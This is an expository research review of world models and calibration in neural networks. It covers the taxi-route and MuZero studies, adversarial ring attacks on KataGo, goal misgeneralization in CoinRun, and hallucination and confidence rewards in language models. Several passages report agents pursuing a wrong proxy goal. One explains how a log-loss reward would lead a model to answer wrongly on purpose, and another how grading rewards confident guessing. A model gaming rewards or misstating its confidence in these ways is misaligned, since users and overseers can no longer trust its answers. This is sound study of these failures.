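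Another process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They followed the distances between next-digit forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that made no difference to its current forecast. This makes sense because training scores the forecast at every position, and discarding a distinction now can make the forecast worse a few digits later.

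These results are the clearest support for the selection argument from inside a network, but the conditions were favourable. The processes had three to five hidden states, all of which recur constantly, so no domain was rare. Shai and colleagues also point out that in a realistic setting, such as a board game or natural language, the full belief would need more numbers than the network has activations. The network would have to compress the belief, and they leave open what information would be lost. They did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates.

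### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used a much larger hidden world, the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets of Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a taxi's origin, its destination and its turns as compass directions, and the network had to predict the next turn. They trained separate networks on shortest paths, on "noisy" shortest paths (the best routes after random changes to street lengths) and on random walks.

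For pairs of places that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the networks' ordinary routes were legal from start to finish, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

However, legal moves are weak evidence of an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns of 1,000 rows each. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice, so a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

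They therefore looked at longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination have exactly the same legal continuations. They tested whether the networks treated such routes alike, with a score of 1 for a perfect map. The random-walk network scored 0.50, the shortest-path network 0.10 and the noisy shortest-path network 0.05.

They also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk network generated. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. Random errors could not explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate reconstruction.

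Finally, they tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The destination always remained reachable. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No forced turns | 1% of turns forced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
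| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes average just under 40 turns, so forcing 1% of turns affects about a third of routes of that length. The network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single forced turn usually ruined a route. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so training only on them can't correct the network's errors about what to do after one.

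More data of the same kind didn't help. The noisy shortest-path network was trained on more than ten times as many routes as the shortest-path network but coped no better with detours. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced moves on it, while one trained on artificially generated games continued almost perfectly. Expert games, like efficient routes, leave out most of the situations that follow a mistake.

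### An accurate map that the network misreads

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map after all. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern representing that intersection. By matching new activity to these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

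They then tested whether the network uses this information. For a taxi one turn from its destination, they removed the pattern for its actual position and added the pattern for an intersection where a different turn led to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network chose the turn that was right for the new position. It never did so without the edit.

The network also represents streets. When it received the pattern for an intersection and then a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%.

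The failures come from the way the network stores the map. It has 1,600 activations per layer for more than 4,500 intersections, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. The pattern for the taxi's true position is usually the strongest, but when it weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger and lead to an illegal turn.

The network's signal for the taxi's correct position weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in a test modelled on the map reconstruction. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test routes. That share fell to 2.7% when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal throughout each route. The same change raised the success rate from 63% to 72% on a test with forced turns. This improvement shows that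 the map was usable, although the network still failed on many detours.

Their explanation also changes what the earlier test results mean. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network's activity identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test of equal continuations. The errors came later, when the continuations led into unfamiliar states.

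These errors are less harmful because the network has similar patterns for intersections that allow the same turns. If it confuses two of them, it will often still choose a legal turn. In the training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the network learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. This is roughly what we would expect from Dalla Riva's cost of merging states, since confusing two intersections with the same legal turns has little effect on the next prediction.

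The shortest-path network is different because it lacks a good map, so its errors can't come from misreading one. By the same measure, only 12.7% of intersections reached 90% accuracy, and a test of whether its activity predicted the next intersection succeeded for 23.5% of turns. Vafa and colleagues had identified the current intersection from this network's activity 91% of the time, but they used a different method and averaged over positions on routes. This averaging gives busy intersections more weight, so it can hide poor accuracy at quiet ones.

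The shape of the network also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers greatly improved performance on the taxi task, while making the layers wider had hardly any effect. Beckmann and colleagues likewise found that a network with as many layers as the large random-walk network, but less than a quarter of the width, confused intersections only a third as often. The two networks' maps were about equally good, so the smaller network's advantage was in locating itself on the map.

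### Accurate orbits without the force law

Vafa's group ran a related test on planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer that predicted the paths of planets very accurately, then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should easily work out the forces on the planets. But the formula they found to match this network's force predictions made no physical sense.

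More data does not seem to solve the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces were still missing after training on 20 billion tokens (the units the data is divided into), and treats the reason as an open question.

Part of the explanation is probably that training penalized errors in position but not in force. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network can likewise predict positions very well by continuing ellipses correctly, without representing forces. In the experiments of Shai and colleagues, by contrast, discarding a distinction would have made later predictions worse, so the training penalty favored keeping it.

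Failing to learn the underlying law does hurt a model's performance when the task changes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that models that did better on this kind of test also did better after further training on new tasks that depend on the same laws.

### MuZero and the actions it avoids

The taxi networks learned from routes that researchers had chosen. MuZero, the game-playing program whose training Grimm and colleagues connected to value equivalence, learns from its own play, so its behaviour determines which situations it learns about.

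MuZero's learned model predicts rewards, the value of future positions and the program's own choice of actions, but not what the screen will look like. MuZero chooses a move by using the model to simulate many sequences of actions. A separate part of the network, the policy prior, guides which actions to try first.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They measured the model's error by comparing the reward it predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real game gave for the same sequence. Later rewards counted slightly less.

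The first test used the behaviour policy, which the agent follows to generate its training data. The model's error was close to zero for short sequences but grew with their length, even though the longest sequences were only ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model was therefore not fully accurate even for the behaviour it had learned from.

They then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. In all three games, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. The pattern seemed clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour had become more predictable.

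Sequences of unusual actions quickly become very rare as they get longer. An agent that chooses each of four unusual actions 5% of the time will perform all four in a row about once in 160,000 attempts. A planner can still simulate that sequence any number of times, so it can easily rely on predictions that the agent has hardly ever tested.

Such errors can also hide better policies. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when they evaluated policies the same agents learned later. If a model undervalues a better policy, a longer search in that model won't find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because sequences of five actions were too short to show much difference in reward.

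He et al. next measured how much planning with the model helps. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed MuZero's separate estimates of the value of future positions. They also ran versions of the search in which the policy prior no longer favoured any action. This search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, although much less well than with a perfect model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

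With the policy prior restored, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was much smaller than with a perfect model. In Breakout, planning did no better than the prior alone. He and colleagues also confirmed in Cart Pole that the prior kept the search closer to actions the agent would normally take, where the model's errors were smaller.

Favoring familiar actions partly compensates for the model's errors, but it probably also helps preserve them, because MuZero collects little data on the actions it avoids, just as an animal that never tries an edible fruit doesn't find out it is edible. MuZero chooses some actions at random, so it can still correct these errors, but it will do so most slowly for the actions it takes least.

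### Go programs and rings of stones

A Go program that trains by self-play faces an opponent with the same habits. If both sides misjudge a position in the same way, neither will exploit the mistake, and the results of its games may never reveal it.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but it won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

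KataGo's forecasts in these games were extremely inaccurate. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, then suddenly predicted a loss, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. Other programs make the same error. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without computer assistance to beat several leading programs.

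In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, at least when KataGo searched a little before each move. But Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the retrained program, and the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

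*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this contest and tested two further defences. The first repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times, with 18% of the program's training games played against the latest adversary. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer. The table shows how often adversaries won, with the number of positions the defending program searched per move in brackets.

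| Defence | Original adversary | Adversary trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's retraining, version of May 2023 | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo's retraining, version of December 2023 | no wins | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo's retraining, version of May 2024 | not reported | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | low single digits | 42% (65,536) |
| Transformer network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

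All the new adversaries in the table attack rings, although the rings differ in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. Human players find the variants about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that uses an unrelated trick to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

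The repairs made the programs harder to beat. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% at that setting against an unrepaired KataGo. Training a program against any fixed attack also takes little compute, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might one day cover every variant.

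KataGo's developer suggested that a convolutional network might judge whether a group of stones is safe by using a local rule that fails for large groups. The transformer also lost games, which shows that the weakness does not depend on convolution. Self-play itself is one remaining possible cause, because a program whose opponent matches it in strength and reasoning may rarely explore unusual positions.

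Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes at all, but their evidence is mostly behavioural. Wang and colleagues had compared KataGo's activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed a ring. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few groups of units responded very differently. Retraining KataGo had changed the activity of the same units. The network therefore does respond when a ring closes, although this may fall well short of a general representation of rings.

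### How much exposure corrects a wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the right end. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

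In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This differs from a loss of skill, which might make the agent fall into a pit or get stuck. Goal misgeneralization requires a training environment varied enough to teach general skills, and some other goal that is correlated with the reward during training but not in the new environment.

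Agents that run right often hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues then tested how many training levels need randomly placed coins to correct the error. They trained agents with different shares of these levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the number of test levels in which the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

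This is a strong effect for a small change in the score. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of the levels where it has been moved, it loses the reward in the other 45%. Those levels make up 2% of the total, so the agent loses only about 0.9% of the total reward. But 2% is not especially rare, since a set of 100,000 levels would include 2,000 with moved coins.

Varying the coin's position within part of the level can be enough to correct the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere, including positions not used in training.

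Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze experiment. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes with cheese placed anywhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that cheese near the corner is easy to find from there, so an agent with the wrong goal could still earn most of the reward.

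Agents of this kind have a critic, which estimates the value of each situation, and an actor, which chooses actions. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to situations at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The actor had a different fault, which appeared when the researchers made the end wall passable. The critic gave the highest values to situations just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached it. The actor's behaviour would therefore have been a poor guide to the critic's estimates.

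### Why some corrections carry over

The share of corrective examples in training can't by itself explain which corrections generalized. Moving the coin in 2% of levels helped CoinRun agents reach coins wherever they were placed, while a Go program that faced attacks in 18% of its training games remained vulnerable to new variants of the same attack.

Part of the difference lies in how the researchers tested the agents. The CoinRun test levels had randomly placed coins, so the result is an average, which can look good even if a few positions still cause failures. The Go researchers instead trained an adversary to find the remaining failures. Against a fixed opponent, KataGo's repair also looks nearly complete. An adversary that chose the coin's position might have found weaknesses in the corrected CoinRun agents, just as a strong optimizer finds the few options with faulty estimates.

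How much training has to change the network probably matters too. A CoinRun agent can already process the screen and move around the level, so it mainly needs to learn to head for a different target. A Go program has to determine how a long ring of stones connects and how many empty points are next to it, and the rule it learns from one ring may not work for another.

The random-walk taxi network had an advantage here because routes to many different destinations use the same streets, so practice on one route also improves the representation of streets on others. The same happens with a parameter that serves two domains with the same true probability. The network seldom practised the separate skill of finding its position after a long, unfinished journey.

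The source of the error also differed between experiments. In the random-walk network, the map was accurate but the way it was used was wrong. In the shortest-path network and MuZero, the representation itself was inaccurate outside familiar behaviour, though MuZero's search reduced the effect by mostly staying within that behaviour. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were clearly wrong, but we can't tell from them whether the network failed to represent the coin or represented it and gave it no value.

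The location of the fault affects which repairs are likely to work. Beckmann and colleagues could improve the random-walk network without retraining it, by strengthening a signal it already had. They expect that training on more long, unfinished journeys would also help, but they did not test this. The same edit would do little for the shortest-path network, which would first have to learn most of the map.

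## Measurements of language models

Companies usually train a language model in two stages, which put different selection pressures on the same network. In pretraining, gradient descent produces a base model by lowering the log loss of the network's predictions of each token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In post-training, the company trains the base model further on sample dialogues, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for correct answers. Log loss is a proper loss, whereas a reward for correct answers depends only on the answer. Comparing a model before and after post-training therefore helps to show what happens to calibration when training no longer penalizes the forecasts themselves.

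In an early comparison from its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the base model's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, but became less so after reinforcement learning. Each answer in that test was a single token. Most questions allow many wordings of the same answer, which makes confidence harder to measure.

### Confidence in a meaning

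A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording has its own probability, which differs from the probability that the model will name Paris in any form. To estimate the latter, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, picking each token at random with the probability the model gave it. They then grouped the answers by meaning, using a second language model when simple text matching wasn't enough.

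The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, so the model never has to state a number. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", its semantic confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models (SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning (mathematics only).

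Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. For example, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on competition mathematics of 0.017 with short answers and 0.031 with full sentences. The error rose to 0.203 with step-by-step reasoning.

The post-trained version of the same model had errors between 0.126 and 0.947, depending on the style of answer. An error of 0.947 almost certainly means the model gave nearly the same answer all 50 times and was nearly always wrong. Some Qwen models reasoned at length when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers had to discard those responses, so the most extreme figures may partly reflect formatting. But post-trained models from other families were often overconfident too.

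Larger base models were more accurate but no better calibrated. Earlier studies had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, so this result may depend on how calibration is measured. The result makes sense for semantic calibration, because a small model that is right 10% of the time is calibrated if its answers vary enough to give it a confidence of 10%.

### Why predicting text can calibrate answers

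Pretraining never scores a model on the meaning of a whole answer. A predictor is calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its forecasts lowers a proper loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues extend this theorem to language models to explain their semantic calibration. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence, the total probability of every wording of its most likely answer, is 70%. Lowering that total to 60% by making each wording less likely would reduce the log loss by about 0.023 nats per question. If the network can easily learn this adjustment, training should already have made it.

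The network can only make the adjustment one token at a time, starting with the first, so it has to be able to predict how likely it is to give each answer before it generates any text. This doesn't require identifying the correct answer. The prediction is easy for a question about the capital of France, because the meaning of the answer is largely settled before the wording.

Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition. When a solution opens with "First we work out the price of the apples", the model can't yet predict how often its reasoning would lead to 42, because the solution could still end in almost any number. By the time the model writes 42, the preceding lines nearly determine the number, but they don't show how often other attempts would have ended differently. Reasoning produces answers that the model could not have given immediately, which is why it is useful and also why the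 model can't predict those answers beforehand.

Base models that reason are usually underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers is nearly always right, but it may account for only 30 of them because mistakes in the other attempts produce various wrong numbers. The semantic confidence is then 60%, while the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%. A 60% chance would still be right for a single attempt, so the underconfidence applies more to the majority vote than to any single answer.

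Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation by giving five Qwen2.5 base models a small set of extra weights and training these to output the final answer immediately, producing each answer as often as the original model did. The models that could easily learn this were the well-calibrated ones. They included every model except those that reasoned step by step and the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This supports the explanation, although the test covered only one model family and one dataset. The proof is also incomplete because it assumes that pretraining finds every easy adjustment.

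Under this explanation, a model is calibrated in a domain only if it can recognize questions from that domain and the domain makes up a reasonable share of the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from much of what people write. Their four datasets each contain thousands of questions on familiar topics, so good results on them can't rule out large errors in a small domain.

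### Calibration after post-training

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate sample dialogues, and that second version after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The model remained fairly well calibrated after imitation training, which uses log loss, but was much less calibrated after DPO, which doesn't use a proper loss. This comparison is more informative than one between base and post-trained models in general, because it separates the change of loss from the change to a dialogue format.

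Rewarding a model for correct answers leads to overconfidence. Suppose a question has three possible answers, whose true chances of being right are 40%, 35% and 25%. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its chance will be right 34.5% of the time, while one that always gives the most likely answer will be right 40% of the time. Training on correctness therefore favours a model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples. Its semantic confidence is then 100%, although its accuracy is 40%.

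The network may still contain the original, accurate estimate of 40% but, like the mouse that runs from every shadow, follow a rule for acting that hides it. Poor semantic calibration after post-training therefore doesn't show that the internal representation has become worse.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the confidence a post-trained model states in words is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities. They also cite evidence that dialogue training makes models more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user.

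### Facts that appear once

A calibrated base model can still be wrong often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Plausible falsehoods like these are often called hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues analyse facts that follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by encountering them. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. The next birthday from the same source will therefore belong to someone whose birthday the text hasn't mentioned about 20% of the time. Alan Turing devised this method of estimating how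 much a sample has missed.

A base model that matches the statistics of its training text will state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the source of that text would. Nearly all of these birthdays will be wrong, since only one of 365 dates is right for each person. The errors mostly concern people whose birthdays never appeared in training, and the number of birthday facts that appeared exactly once indicates how many such people there are. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should therefore expect errors on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

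The full theorem includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of examples and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so the bound can't be much higher.

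δ is the difference between the share of training examples to which the model gives more than a threshold probability and the share of its own outputs above that threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that if these shares differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the log loss. Pretraining should therefore make δ small, for much the same reason that it should produce semantic calibration.

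A model can be calibrated overall and still get rare facts wrong. Suppose 80% of questions ask for birthdays the model has memorized, and it gives the right date with certainty. The other 20% concern unfamiliar people, and it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. At both levels of confidence, its probabilities match how often the dates are correct. But if it has to output a date every time, it will be wrong on 19.9% of all questions. A user can't tell from a single answer whether the model has memorized the date, but could by drawing many answers to the same question.

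A language model can avoid these errors if, for example, it looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a model is not calibrated in the sense used here, because its outputs don't match the distribution of training text. Post-training can therefore reduce false statements by moving a model away from that distribution, for instance by teaching it to abstain.

### Refinements of the bound

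Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound in 2024. The bound depends on how one groups statements when checking calibration. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that with a single group even a constant forecast counts as calibrated, while finer groups require the model's probabilities to be closer to the true ones.

The 2024 version also left open the possibility that more data would solve the problem, because without an extra assumption its bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually permits an error rate of zero. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements not in its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if its training data leave out a significant share of what the source contains. Das and Srivastava prove that a model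 that innovates will also, with high probability, produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated and however much data it has.

Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true as far as the model can tell. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it has never seen. The result therefore applies to facts without a pattern and doesn't show that every new statement carries the same risk.

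*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that a model can't always avoid falsehoods by producing a narrower range of statements. For some collections of languages in the paper's mathematical setting, narrowing the range doesn't lower the error rate below a certain level, and accepting more errors doesn't widen the range beyond a certain point.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, and guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%.

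Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining, but perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that guesses can outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Suppose two models know the answers to 70% of the questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The one that abstains when unsure scores 70%, while the one that guesses scores 79% on average.

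They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The table shows the result for a model with a 30% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
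|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | answer |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | abstain |

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such thresholds, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the many benchmarks that reward guessing. This is an argument about incentives, and measuring how much guessing comes from grading would require training the same model under different scoring rules.

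### Rewards for accurate confidence

Researchers have begun to put calibration into the reward itself. The usual method for training a model to reason, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages guessing, just as the benchmarks do. Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model states a confidence q along with its answer. The reward is

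c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a probability q equal to p, which gives an expected reward of p². A model with a 30% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30%, and −0.27 if it states 90%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

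Log loss is a proper loss, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that using it here would give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If the model had a 30% chance of being right and stated that confidence honestly, its expected reward would be 0.3 for correctness minus 0.61 for log loss, or −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would receive a reward of 0. The deliberately wrong answer would have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%. Squared error removes the incentive because an honest answer with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p², which is never negative.

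Averaging over all confidence thresholds, as *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does, gives the same reward up to a constant factor. Suppose the model answers only when its stated confidence q is above a threshold t, earning 1 − t for a correct answer and losing t for a wrong one. Averaging over every t from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a correct answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the RLCR reward. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses squared error but includes the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

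However, confidence stated in words can be unstable. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model trained with RLCR stated different confidences for answers that meant the same thing. They therefore proposed Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), which doesn't use stated confidence. During training, the model gives eight answers to each question. A correct answer receives extra reward for each other answer that agrees with it, and a wrong answer receives extra reward for each that disagrees with it. If three of the eight answers are wrong, each wrong answer receives more reward when the three differ from one another than when they agree.

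A model that is nearly always wrong can earn almost the maximum for this extra reward by scattering its wrong answers, without learning any right ones. Yu and colleagues therefore add the extra reward to the ordinary reward for correctness and increase its weight as training goes on.

Three models were trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and tested on HotpotQA and three other question sets. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, first for HotpotQA and then as an average over the other three. Rewarding Doubt is another method that trains stated confidence.

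| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 29.5 / 13.2 | 30.5 / 24.4 | 25.6 / 18.2 |
| RLVR | 25.7 / 16.2 | 30.1 / 24.3 | 25.3 / 19.0 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 17.6 / 20.4 | 16.1 / 10.9 | 9.9 / 14.5 |
| RLCR | 17.6 / 15.9 | 23.7 / 18.7 | 21.2 / 17.4 |
| CSR | 9.8 / 11.1 | 11.5 / 10.9 | 9.7 / 14.1 |

All three calibration methods reduced the error in the training domain, but on the other question sets, both methods that use stated confidence increased Llama's error. CSR lowered the average error outside the training domain for all three models, but only by about 15% for Llama, compared with 67% on HotpotQA. Training on correctness alone changed calibration less than one might expect from the comparison of base and post-trained models, and slightly improved it on HotpotQA.

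The comparison between methods isn't quite fair, because the figures for Rewarding Doubt and RLCR use stated confidence and the others use confidence derived from repeated answers. The derived measure, used by Yu and colleagues, also differs from Nakkiran's semantic confidence. If six of eight answers agree and the other two agree with each other, Nakkiran's measure gives 75% and Yu's gives 57%. Some of the apparent miscalibration may therefore come from the choice of measure.

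A low calibration error can also come with a loss of knowledge. Rewarding Doubt gave Mistral a lower average calibration error outside the training domain, but the model's accuracy fell from 42% to 19% on one of the three sets and from 38% to 18% on another. With CSR, accuracy on both sets stayed about the same or rose slightly.

### Figures for models of 2026

Post-trained models remain badly overconfident on very hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Scale AI publishes the results and calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence, giving extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The table shows results from February 2026, taken from the wiki page *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

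| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of these models, but its calibration error was close to that of a model that never expressed doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro expressed somewhat more doubt, though far less than their accuracy warranted. Errors in the answer key may exaggerate this overconfidence, because a model that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. An independent investigation in 2025 suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

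Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, measures how often newer models abstain on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The overall score ranges from −100 to 100.

In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis gave the highest score, 33, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 20 to GPT-5.5. It later ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. The benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, so these scores may not be comparable with newer ones.

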